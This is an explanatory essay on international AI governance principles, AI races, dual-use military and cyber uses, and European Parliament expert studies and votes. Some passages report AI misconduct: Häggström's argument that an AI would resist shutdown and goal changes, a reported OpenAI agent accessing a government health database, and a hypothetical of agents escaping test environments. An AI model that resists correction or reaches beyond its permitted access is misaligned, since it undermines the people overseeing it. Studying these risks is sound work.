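# International principles for governing AI: universal rules, the AI race, and military and cyber uses

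## What is being governed, by whom, and what "race" means

International principles for artificial intelligence are general statements of how people should build and use AI, written for every country or for as many as will join. Governments, parliaments, UN agencies and scholars have been proposing them since the late 2010s. One motive is that companies sell the same systems across borders, and rules that differ between countries cost everyone money. The other is fear of a race. If states or companies compete to build the most capable systems, each may neglect safety to avoid falling behind, and none can easily stop alone. People disagree about how far such a race exists and whether shared principles would do anything about it.

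The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That includes both a modern spam filter and a model that writes whole programs. Talk of an AI race mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

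In December 2026 the leading public frontier models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone may download and run are Chinese, and they trail by some months. Frontier models now work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps on a computer on their own, and they often complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. As recently as March 2019, Boucher (2019) wrote in *Why artificial intelligence matters*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that AI "barely lives up to the loosest definitions of intelligence". Governments drafted the first international principles around that time, when AI systems were much weaker.

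### "Should" and "shall"

A principle states in general terms how people should build or use AI and leaves the detailed rules to others. A typical example, Principle 1.4 of the OECD's text, is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, so that they do not pose unreasonable risks. The drafters deliberately left open what makes a risk unreasonable and who assesses it, because they wanted a text "flexible enough to stand the test of time".

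A technical standard is a document of specific requirements that a recognised standards body adopts. The legal definition in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) adds that compliance "is not compulsory". The most often mentioned example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023). An organisation that follows it sets up policies and procedures for managing its AI risks, then regularly checks and corrects them. ISO says the standard addresses the organisation rather than the details of particular AI applications. A firm's compliance is therefore evidence about its policies and practices, and only indirectly about how a given model behaves.

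Soft law consists of declarations, recommendations and codes that states or firms endorse without taking on a legal duty. One example is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026, as listed in the OECD's policy database), which UNESCO adopted on 23 November 2021 and states implement voluntarily. It is addressed mainly to governments, and *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out that it offers technology companies only ethical guidance. Lawyers usually count technical standards as soft law too, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) does. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), soft law on AI has grown far faster than hard law and is more plentiful.

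A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys international AI instruments, only one of which is binding: the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius. The Council of Europe (2026) reported that Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026. Signing only announces an intention to join; the legal duties come with ratification, and the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists one, by the European Union in May 2026. China is not on the list of signatories.

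"Principle" describes what a text contains, while "soft" and "binding" describe its force, so the same principle can appear in a soft text or a binding one. Accountability, for example, is nearly the same idea in the OECD's principles and the Convention, but the first uses "should" and the second "shall". Under the OECD's principles, AI actors "should be accountable". Under Article 9 of the Convention, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure accountability".

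Drafters of binding texts also borrow from non-binding ones. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and ten months later almost the same sentence appeared in the Convention, with "can influence" changed to "may influence". EU lawmakers also used the OECD's definition for their AI Act. Legislators can also give a voluntary technical standard legal effect by naming it in a statute.

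Even binding texts can require little. The Convention mostly leaves out research and development on systems that nobody can use yet, which is the stage at which a race between laboratories would take place. Each party may either apply the treaty's principles to private companies, as Norway chose to do, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine did.

### The bodies that write the texts

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, including the United States but not China, that compares policies and sets common standards. Countries outside it can also adhere to its AI principles, which now have 47 adherents in total. In June 2019 the G20 leaders, including China's, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, is separate from the EU and lets non-European states join some of its treaties.

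UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. In the UN General Assembly, every member state has one vote, and resolutions are non-binding recommendations. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. The Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, can veto them. The UN arms conference in Geneva is the meeting of states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through added protocols. These states discuss autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. They work by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

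The European Parliament, the EU's elected assembly, passes most EU law, including the AI Act, jointly with the national governments. It gets research from three sources. The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) writes briefings and analyses for members. The STOA panel, a group of members, commissions work on science and technology. The policy departments provide the Parliament's committees with studies, often written by outside academics.

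These studies are advice, not the Parliament's opinion, even when its name is on the cover. For example, the Parliament's website describes a well-known collection, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), as "four opinion pieces". According to *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2018), it grew out of a STOA workshop in October 2017. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued there for optimism about human progress, and four speakers from different disciplines then addressed whether optimism about AI is rational. The four later wrote up their positions, each free to argue in their own way.

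The essays in *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* by Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018), the Spanish edition of a study for the European Parliament, disagree with one another. The computer scientist Peter Bentley dismisses runaway superintelligence as fantasy and cites the statistician Olle Häggström, another contributor, for the view he is attacking. In the last essay, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues for a global charter on AI. A notice at the front states that the authors are solely responsible for the content and that their opinions do not necessarily reflect the Parliament's, so the charter is Metzinger's proposal, not the Parliament's.

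### Three processes called a race

*Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Csernatoni, 2024) discusses a global race for AI supremacy, a regulatory race and an arms race. Csernatoni is wary of this vocabulary and asks who benefits when such contests are presented as inevitable. The term is also ambiguous, because people who warn of an "AI race" may mean any of these three processes, which have different causes.

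Work can move to wherever the rules are laxest. Boucher raises this possibility about research that some people would ban outright, such as attempts to create artificial consciousness. Developers could go underground or move to countries unable or unwilling to enforce the ban. If one country forbids such experiments and a laboratory moves its staff across the border, the experiments continue, the first country loses the jobs and the oversight, and other governments conclude that strictness is not worthwhile. This is a race to the bottom, in which safety standards fall because work goes to whoever demands least, and it can happen without anyone being in a hurry.

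If enough countries share a minimum standard, developers have nowhere attractive to move to avoid it. A jurisdiction with a large market can also regulate the products sold there, wherever they were built, as the EU does when it applies the AI Act to companies that place systems on its market. This approach doesn't reach work whose results never enter that market.

Competitors can also cut precautions to finish first, even in the same city and under the same law. In an invented example, two firms want a contract worth 100, which goes to whichever delivers first. With full testing, a firm's product has a 2% chance of failing disastrously and forfeiting the money; with hurried testing, the chance is 10%. If both test fully, each has an even chance of delivering first and can expect 49. If only one hurries, it wins for certain and can expect 90, while the other gets nothing. If both hurry, each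 can expect 45. Each firm can therefore expect more by hurrying, whatever the other does, but if both hurry, they are worse off than if neither had, and the public faces five times the risk of a disaster. People usually have this structure in mind when they say that competition erodes safety, and Stuart Armstrong and colleagues built a well-known mathematical model around a version of it.

These two firms need an enforced minimum standard for testing, or an agreement that each can check the other is keeping. Heavy liability for accidents would also make rushing less attractive, as would splitting the contract so that the runner-up gets a share. Harmonising laws between countries would not help, because both firms are already subject to the same law.

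Finally, states may arm because their rivals do. For example, a state might install drones that automatically shoot down intruders along its border, purely for protection. Its neighbour cannot inspect the software and has to consider that the same drones could protect an invading army, so it buys its own. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond. This can lead to an arms race, in which rival states build up military capability in response to one another, even if neither side wants a war.

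Product rules and liability law do not cover this case because the buyers are governments. The traditional remedies are limits that both sides can observe, verification that each side is keeping an agreement, and channels for explaining what a new system is for. These are hard to arrange for software because a state can copy or alter it secretly.

A remedy for one kind of race can make another worse. A government that fears a rival's army may spend heavily on its own AI companies and urge them to move fast, which gives them another reason to shorten their tests. Strict testing rules at home slow companies that are rushing, but may also send some of their work abroad. So there is no general answer to whether common principles would "stop the race".

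### One model, three uses

Separate rules for civil, military and cyber uses of AI are hard to write because the technology is dual use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. Boucher gives the example of a drone, where the techniques that let it sense and avoid a collision can also steer it towards a target. According to Boucher, inventions mostly passed from the military to civilians in the early decades, but by 2019 they mostly passed the other way. Companies with mostly civilian customers have since supplied technology directly to Ukraine's armed forces, and Csernatoni lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google among them.

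General-purpose models shorten it further. With the drone, an engineer had to move a technique from one system into another, whereas the user of a frontier model only has to type a different request. A web server's owner may ask a model to find a flaw in the server's code in order to repair it, and an intruder may ask the same in order to break in. The model does the same work for both until the last step. An army may also use the same model to summarise intelligence reports.

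Treaty drafters have mostly dealt with this by exempting certain purposes. The Council of Europe's Convention excludes national defence altogether and allows parties to exempt activities that protect national security, provided these respect international law. The treaty therefore covers a model when a health ministry uses it but not when the army uses the same model. Rules about uses leave a model available for any use they omit, whereas a rule about the model itself, such as a compulsory test before release, also affects military and cyber uses, whether or not its drafters intended this. This is one reason defence ministries take an interest in what look like consumer regulations.

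### What can count as evidence

No one can observe the same world both with and without common principles, so the evidence on races and their remedies is indirect. The kinds of evidence available also vary considerably in strength.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | What informed people expect, and how far they disagree | Events without precedent, on which experts have no track record |
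| Argument | Whether a conclusion follows from its premises | Whether the premises are true |
| Texts and votes | What states will endorse in public, and in which words | Whether they act accordingly |
| Mathematical models | Which assumptions suffice to produce a race, and what would ease it | Whether real competitors resemble the assumptions |
| War games | How players choose under simulated pressure, and what planners overlooked | How often the same would happen in a real crisis |
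| The record of companies and states | What competitors did when something was at stake | What they would have done without a rival |
| Battlefield reports | How military AI performs in actual use | Matters that the warring sides have reason to hide or exaggerate |
| Cyber tests and incidents | What a model can do on a known network, and what some attackers have done | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported, and networks unlike the test |

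## The global challenges named in studies for the European Parliament

Since 2017 the European Parliament has asked experts several times which dangers of AI deserve its attention. The 2018 collection *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, by Bentley and colleagues, began with a request from María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal member, who asked the STOA panel to hold an event on whether people can be optimistic about AI. In her foreword she clearly favours optimism. She blames resistance to new technology on an ancestral tendency towards pessimism, and she warns lawmakers not to legislate about problems that don't exist.

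STOA took one speaker from each of four disciplines because, as Boucher explains, no discipline has a monopoly on wisdom and academics often debate only within their own. The speakers disagreed, but we can't infer from the panel how common each view was, since a panel chosen for variety will include a sceptic whether a tenth of the profession is sceptical or half. All four worked at European universities, and none represented an army or a company building the systems.

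### Is there anything to fear?

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told the workshop that AI would never have the general intelligence needed to threaten humanity seriously, according to *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017).

Bentley bases his chapter on three "laws". First, a system becomes more intelligent only if someone sets it harder problems and rewards success, so a number-plate reader left to modify itself will never become anything else. Second, more computing power doesn't help by itself, because each new kind of problem needs its own structure. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no algorithm beats all others across all possible problems. Third, developers have to test everything, and testing gets harder very fast. A system that sorts objects by one feature with ten possible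 values, such as colour, has to be tested on ten kinds of object. With two such features there are 100 kinds, and with a hundred features there are 10<sup>100</sup>, too many to ever test in full.

The theorem is weaker support than it looks because it gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern to learn, whereas people want help with problems that do have patterns. Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, gave a simpler reply in the same collection. He argued that open-ended problem-solving algorithms exist, since the human brain already runs one. In his view, it takes dogmatic faith to be certain that nobody will find another within a century.

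Bentley's view that testing naturally slows AI matters more for races. He quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who could not see why anyone would install such systems widely without a lot of testing. Competition is one reason they might, since a firm in a hurry cuts testing.

Häggström worried about unemployment, an arms race and, more speculatively, a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. He argued that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not have a sensible goal. He also argued that almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to keep itself running, acquire resources and stop people from changing its goal, since all of these help it succeed. It could therefore resist being switched off. Pinker, the workshop's main speaker, answered that engineers should not give machines the goal of survival. Häggström thought this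 missed the point, because a machine would arrive at that goal without being programmed to have it. In a post on his blog, *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, Häggström (2017) also disagreed with Pinker's view that people should not even discuss this kind of risk publicly.

Häggström and Pinker also disagreed about weapons. Häggström quoted a 2015 open letter he had signed with thousands of other scientists. They predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be practically inevitable, because such weapons need no rare materials and anyone could mass-produce them cheaply. Pinker replied that only a madman would build a swarm of robots that use facial recognition to attack people, and that large teams, not lone geniuses, now do the engineering. Häggström answered that a very large team, the Manhattan Project, built the atomic bomb. Pinker's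 argument would answer worries about a rogue inventor, but not about an arms race between governments, which can fund large teams.

Miles Brundage, then a technology policy researcher at Oxford, argued for "conditional optimism" in *Scaling Up Humanity*. His demanding conditions were that people learn to make powerful systems pursue the intended goals, prevent dangerous concentrations of power and avoid races in which developers neglect safety to gain an edge. If they did, Brundage expected AI to speed up science, free people from unwanted work and help states cooperate. Arms control agreements, for example, often fail because the parties cannot monitor each other well enough. AI could sift far more evidence than human inspectors can, and cheap drones could extend the inspectors' reach. Auditors could check the AI's code to ensure that officials see only the data they are entitled to see.

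Brundage assumes for the sake of argument that humanity has already got past the AI race. He says the chapter isn't a prediction, so it can't be used to judge how likely that outcome is. The idea of using AI to police agreements doesn't depend on this assumption, though, and weaker systems could already do some of the policing.

Bentley, Brundage and Häggström all cite the same survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2017), which estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. Bentley dismisses the figure as the kind of hype experts have produced since the 1960s. Brundage uses the survey to show how widely experts differ, and Häggström takes the spread of opinion as a reason to hold no firm view about dates. They differ mostly in how they interpret the same evidence, so more authors using this survey would have added little.

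### Metzinger's charter

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, of the University of Mainz, turned the discussion from optimism and pessimism to risk management. *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* describes five problem domains and a further problem with governance itself, and makes fifteen recommendations to the EU. Metzinger expected that without such measures, a very small number of people in large companies and military institutions would choose the values that guide AI.

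Metzinger started with the race to the bottom because he thought it was the least likely to be solved. He argued that research can move to lax and secretive countries, so safety standards work only if every country doing the research binds itself to them. He compared this to tax evasion by corporations and trusts, where a few permissive countries can undo the efforts of all the others.

The analogy is useful but imperfect, because a company can book its profits in another country without moving any employees, while a laboratory has to move researchers, computers and a power supply. Countries with lax rules should therefore attract AI research less than they attract profits, unless a company can run the risky part remotely.

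Metzinger recommended that the EU write a European AI charter immediately and, at the same time, start a political process towards a global one. To reduce mistrust between states, he suggested looking for common ground in the worst scenarios, which even rivals who disagree about nearly everything may all want to avoid. He thought coordination could prevent the AI race in principle, but that existing incentives made this "a highly unlikely outcome".

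Such pessimism can itself do harm. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, Häggström (2024) distinguishes doubts that AI can be made safe technically from doubts that people can agree not to build something dangerous. Researchers will probably keep working on the technical problem even if its prospects look poor, because it is so interesting. But a company or government that believes nobody else will hold back has less reason to hold back itself, so a forecast that coordination will fail can help make it fail. One reader objected that a government may sincerely want to avoid disaster and still have stronger reasons to race, and Häggström agreed that the incentives conflict. Metzinger at least combined his forecast with a call to try.

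Metzinger considered an arms race arguably the most urgent problem, and thought it too had a rather small chance of being sufficiently solved. As autonomous weapons react faster, it becomes rational for each side to hand them more decisions, and eventually to give up almost all human control. Metzinger thought such a race harder to prevent than the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because most of the research takes place outside public universities. He wanted the EU to ban all research on offensive autonomous weapons on its territory, seek international agreements and begin a major diplomatic initiative against an arms race. He also wanted it to fund research into how much autonomy is ethically and legally acceptable in purely defensive systems.

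Other states often have no way to check whether a system is defensive or offensive, so Europe could follow Metzinger's advice fully and still start a security dilemma by funding defensive systems.

Metzinger thought artificial consciousness was probably far off, but highly uncertain and potentially disastrous. If a machine could suffer, developers could copy it in vast numbers, and it would have no legal status and nobody to represent it. He proposed banning research that aims at artificial consciousness or risks creating it, and funding the study of consciousness and suffering. The word "risks" makes the ban very hard to apply. Metzinger himself said researchers disagree about which systems could be conscious, so an official enforcing the ban wouldn't know which projects to stop.

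He called threats to social cohesion the most complex domain and the most likely to bring surprises. His examples included mass unemployment, the covert steering of political opinion, and surveillance that keeps authoritarian governments in power. His remedies included a fair distribution of the gains from AI, research into a basic income or a negative income tax, and well-timed retraining. He admitted that societies have almost never distributed such gains fairly and that financial incentives discourage it.

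Research ethics was difficult because companies now did most of the leading work in private. Metzinger asked when it would be rational to abandon a line of research, such as work on self-improving systems that aren't reliably aligned with human values. Influenza researchers had set a precedent by voluntarily pausing experiments that could make viruses more contagious or more deadly. He recommended a code of conduct for researchers and training for new specialists in AI ethics, but warned that following a code isn't the same as being ethical.

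All this faces the problem he called the pacing gap, in which institutions move more slowly than the technologies they govern. Metzinger borrowed a proposal from the scholars Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach for a coordination committee, which would track one fast-moving technology, warn of trouble early and act as an honest broker between interested parties. Last, he recommended that the EU develop forms of government that respond to problems much faster. This fits poorly with the first part of the chapter, because a charter that binds every relevant country is about the slowest instrument available, since even the most reluctant of them has to agree to it.

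Metzinger gives no probabilities and, apart from the tax analogy, offers little evidence for his rankings, which reflect his own considered judgment.

### Franke on the balance of power

In 2021 Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote a study for a special committee of the Parliament on how AI affects the EU's power and its relations with other countries. In *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy*, Franke (2021) found that Europeans had largely ignored the question. By May of that year 21 EU members had published national AI strategies, and ministries for the economy or innovation had written or led nearly all of them.

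Franke describes six ways in which AI may shift the balance of power. The rivalry between the United States and China could force Europe to take sides, and could tempt either power to deploy systems before they are ready in order to get ahead. AI could also strengthen authoritarian rule and weaken democracy. China, for example, was already exporting facial recognition software to Zimbabwe and Malaysia. "AI nationalism" is when governments block foreign takeovers, investment or exports to keep the technology at home. Franke's examples include American pressure on the Dutch company ASML not to sell chipmaking equipment to China.

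She also saw power moving from states to companies. She cites a *New York Times* calculation that the ten largest technology firms, with a combined market value of over $10 trillion, would rank as the world's third-largest economy. This exaggerates the point because it compares companies' market value with countries' annual output. She makes a stronger point when she observes that armies have become customers for technology that civilian firms develop.

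Franke reviewed military uses of AI, from sorting drone footage to coordinating swarms, and concluded that none promised an obvious, overwhelming advantage. But even a mistaken belief that a weapon is decisive can start an arms race. She also warned of "flash wars", in which autonomous systems escalate a conflict faster than people can react, much as automated trading has caused sudden stock market crashes.

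The last of the six is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can. Franke seems ambivalent about it. Early in the study she writes that AGI "remains in the realm of science fiction", but some twenty pages later she writes that nobody should dismiss it as such. She includes it because of the 45-year survey estimate that Bentley had mocked. She also argues that a government might strike first if it merely believed an opponent was close to AGI, which could happen even if AGI is impossible. A rumour could therefore do as much damage as AGI itself, and states would need reliable information about one another's research as well as rules for it.

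| Challenge | Metzinger, 2018 | Franke, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower safety standards | Research moves to lax countries | Rivals field immature systems |
| Arms race | Most urgent; ban research on offensive autonomous weapons | Mere belief in a decisive weapon could start one |
| Artificial consciousness | Distant, but potentially disastrous | Not among the six |
| Society and democracy | Unemployment, manipulation, surveillance | Surveillance exports, disinformation, dependence on foreign AI firms |
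| Power of companies | Leading research is hidden from the public | Firms rival states |
| AI beyond human level | One example of research to consider giving up | One of the six |
| Weakness of governments | Too slow | Blind to power politics |

Both studies discuss the arms race but give different advice. Metzinger wanted the EU to stop a whole class of weapons research. Franke wanted EU members to publish military AI strategies, and those in NATO to make sure their systems work with their allies' systems. She urged the EU itself to cooperate closely with the United States and to keep promoting ethical and trustworthy AI abroad. She never says that Europe should join a race, and she notes that many experts reject the term. Still, an outside power might find it hard to distinguish her proposals from the early stages of joining a race.

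The studies name different challenges partly because the committees asked different questions. A philosopher who is asked whether to fear AI will discuss suffering machines, but a defence analyst who is asked about geopolitics will not. The disappearance of artificial consciousness from the studies between 2018 and 2021 is therefore poor evidence that experts had stopped worrying about it.

### Closer to the present

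The Parliament's own researchers focused mostly on AI that already existed. Boucher's 2019 briefing contrasted tools for the early diagnosis of cancer with self-replicating robots that might have extreme consequences "centuries from now", a future he called speculative and unlikely. *Artificial intelligence* (2020), a longer study published by the European Parliamentary Research Service in June, makes the same distinction between current and speculative AI and offers over a hundred options for policy, technology and society. Boucher (2020) points out in *New STOA study on artificial intelligence* that the longer study was timely, because the European Commission had just finished consulting on its plans for AI and the Parliament had voted to set up its special committee.

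Another STOA study of 2020, *The ethics of artificial intelligence* by Eleanor Bird and colleagues, surveys ethical concerns, initiatives that respond to them and national strategies, with warfare as one of its case studies. Such studies were more useful than an essay on superintelligence to members who wanted to regulate hiring software or medical devices. But Metzinger had at least tried to identify which problem to tackle first, and a list of a hundred options doesn't do that.

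By April 2025 the research service was describing AI as part of modern armies. *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing by Sebastian Clapp, reports that the United States and China are investing heavily in the technology, that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have shown AI in combat, and that the EU is paying for joint defence projects. Clapp still treats human control, respect for international law and accidental escalation as open problems. Metzinger had hoped to prevent a military build-up, whereas the briefing presents these problems as conditions on one that is already under way.

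### What the Parliament voted

A resolution, unlike a commissioned study, records what a majority of members support. But the Parliament's resolutions on weapons are not binding, because defence remains largely the responsibility of national governments.

On 12 September 2018, six months after the collection appeared, members voted by 566 to 47 for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems. They urged EU governments to work towards negotiations on a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and insisted on meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of targets. Like Metzinger, they made an exception for defence, excluding from the ban systems that protect troops or civilians against fast threats such as incoming missiles.

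In January 2021 the European Parliament passed a resolution on the military and civil uses of AI by only 364 votes to 274. It again demanded that a human make the decision to kill, and called for an EU strategy to prohibit weapons that no human controls. The resolution also covered public services and other civil matters, and members cast a single vote on the whole text, so the narrow margin doesn't prove that support for a ban had collapsed.

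The special committee's conclusions followed in the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), which the German member Axel Voss guided through Parliament. Members adopted the recommendations on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, as ActuIA reported. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*, they warned that the EU had fallen behind in the global technology race, and wanted public debate to focus on AI's enormous potential to complement humans. They also named risks to privacy and democracy. Their concern about falling behind contrasts with Metzinger's earlier view that Europe should help to stop such a race.

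In January 2026 the Parliament adopted a resolution on drones and new systems of warfare, whose title refers to the EU's need to adapt. These votes show a fairly clear shift from restraint towards military capability, but part of that shift reflects the choice of subject. In 2018 members were discussing weapons that EU forces did not have. By 2026 Russia had been at war with Ukraine for almost four years, and both armies were using drones in huge numbers. A member could have voted for a ban on weapons without human control in 2018 and for more drones in 2026 without changing their mind.

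### How the judgements have aged

Bentley's forecast has proved the least accurate. He wrote that no AI could use one method to process speech, learn a complex video game and plan an investment strategy, and that every new problem would need a new invention. Today a single frontier model can hold a conversation, write whole programs and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. His premises have held up better than his conclusion, because developers did have to set harder problems, invent new structures and test a great deal, which took them a few years.

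Franke's description of AI systems as "narrow" and "brittle" was reasonable in 2021 but soon became outdated, and she was right to include AGI in the list of challenges. She also expected power to shift towards companies, and three companies now make the leading public models. She thought fears that technology firms would refuse to work with armies were probably overdone, and American firms have since supplied Ukraine's army.

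Häggström's advice to hold no firm view about dates still looks sensible. It would have looked sensible under almost any outcome, so he deserves less credit for it than for his specific objection to Bentley.

Metzinger was right that the most important research would stay out of public view, and no global charter binds the countries that do it. Within its own borders, the EU went further than a charter and passed the AI Act, but the Act excludes military uses, and the proposed ban on offensive weapons research was never adopted. The pacing gap has hardly closed. The Council of Europe's convention had still not taken effect two years after it opened for signature, and AI systems changed greatly in that time. Metzinger's worry about conscious machines can't yet be assessed, because researchers still don't agree on how to recognise one.

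The race to the bottom, the first problem he raises, has so far not taken the form he described. The leading laboratories are mostly in the United States and China, where the money, chips and skilled people already were, and have not moved to obscure countries with lax rules. They could move if those two countries imposed strict rules. For now, competition between laboratories under the same law puts more pressure on their safety work than any distant haven does, and a charter aimed only at havens would not address that competition.

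## The arguments for and against universal principles

Metzinger wanted a charter to bind every country that does the relevant research. Others want universal rules for different reasons, and these reasons don't all support the same kind of rule. For example, someone can accept that AI causes harm across borders and still think an agreement among ten countries would deal with it.

### Why every country?

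The most common argument for universal principles is that harm from AI crosses borders. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Rules about which AI products Australians may buy would probably not have prevented this.

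Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a slower kind of harm in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* He points out that cancer detection systems trained on data from rich countries misdiagnose patients elsewhere, because the data leave out darker skin tones and other patterns of disease. An importing country can in principle protect itself by demanding tests on local patients. Many health ministries lack the staff for this, but they need help with testing more than they need every other country to agree to the same rules. The argument for universal rules is strongest where a country can't protect itself, however competent its government is.

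Metzinger argued for global rules because work moves to wherever the rules are laxest. Opponents of global rules start from the same premise. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, calls this movement "innovation arbitrage". His *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) concludes that some technologies will be hard to control at all, because their creators will leave for hospitable countries. Whether global rules could work depends on how many countries could host the work. If only a handful have the chips, electricity and skilled staff, an agreement among them is enough. If developers could do dangerous work on rented computers anywhere, a single country that refused to sign could undermine the agreement, and it would become more attractive to developers as other countries signed.

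Metzinger also feared that a few people in companies and armies would choose AI's values. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in September 2026 that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI" (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because society held the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But national agencies approve most medicines and license most reactors, so his examples support public rules more than universal ones.

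The better reason for universality is that most people affected by these companies' choices can't vote in the countries where the companies are based. American law could restrain American companies, but Americans would then be choosing for everyone else. Existing international efforts have done little to fix this. According to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a 2024 UN report found that 118 countries were in none of the major AI governance initiatives and only seven, all developed, were in every one.

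Shared terms are useful even to states that distrust each other. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident. Suppose two governments promise to report incidents to each other, but one counts every case in which an agent leaves its test environment and the other counts only cases that cause damage. If the second government reports nothing for a year, the first can't tell whether no agents got out, some got out without causing damage, or its rival's laboratories hid incidents.

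Unclear terms also weaken treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that verification typically works by detecting violations. Nobody can detect a violation of a rule that the parties read differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that effective checks would let countries be careful without fearing that an adversary would exploit their caution by cutting corners. This argument applies most directly to races. But it assumes that unclear terms hold agreements back, when often the obstacle is probably that governments don't want them.

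Finally, human rights already apply everywhere, so supporters can say they are asking states to keep existing commitments rather than adopt new values. Oweke gives the example of European authorities that use AI to check asylum seekers' identities, judge their credibility and detect lies. A wrong result could send someone back to persecution, which refugee law already forbids, whether an official or a machine made the mistake. A principle of accountability adds that somebody must be able to explain the decision and correct it. The argument's weak points are coverage and enforcement. Human rights treaties mostly bind states, while companies build most of the systems, and Thierer points out that the United States has not joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

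### Two inspectors and one principle

Critics object that principles are too vague to guide decisions, since two AI companies can endorse the same principle, do opposite things and both sincerely believe they comply. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, noted that at least 84 initiatives had published high-level statements on AI ethics, and that these resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Doctors work with principles that are about as general, but Mittelstadt argued that they can do so because medicine has four things that AI development lacks: a common aim and a duty to the patient, long-standing professional norms, proven methods of putting principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold doctors to account.

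"Human oversight" is a good test of universal principles because so many governments endorse it. In 2023 over 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a text on military AI that mentions "appropriate safeguards and human oversight of the use of AI systems". Thierer observes that the text also warns of the military disadvantage of adopting AI too slowly, which leaves each state to decide how to balance oversight against speed.

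Suppose a hospital uses a triage tool that scores how urgently each patient needs a doctor, and a nurse can change the score. One inspector passes the hospital because a human approves every score. Another fails it after watching for a morning and finding that the nurse spends ten seconds on each patient and has changed two of the last thousand scores. The word "oversight" doesn't settle which inspector is right. Two changes in a thousand could mean that the nurse has stopped thinking about the scores or that the tool is excellent.

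The inspectors need a way to tell these apart. They could agree on a test in which the hospital mixes 50 simulated patients with deliberately wrong scores into the nurses' work each month, and the nurses must correct at least 45 of those scores. Senior doctors would have to decide the right scores in advance. The nurses would also need enough time, access to the patient's vital signs as well as the score, and a guarantee that nobody will penalise them for overruling the tool. Both inspectors could then count the corrected scores and reach the same verdict.

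No large social network that uses a system to remove forbidden posts could meet the hospital's rules. If users publish ten million posts a day and a person needs a minute to read each, checking them all would take almost 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Oversight has to take other forms here, such as checking samples, hearing appeals and changing the system when errors rise.

| What the inspectors must settle | Triage tool | Moderation system |
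|---|---|---|
| When a person steps in | Before the patient goes to wait | After the decision, on appeal or in a random sample |
| What that person sees | Symptoms, vital signs and the score | The post, its context and the relevant rule |
| What that person may do | Change any score without penalty | Restore posts, change settings, stop the system |
| What counts as a pass | Nurses correct 45 of 50 planted errors | Staff recheck 1,000 random decisions a day and settle 95% of appeals within 24 hours |
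| Who decides what is an error | Senior doctors | Whoever wrote the platform's rules, or the national legislature |

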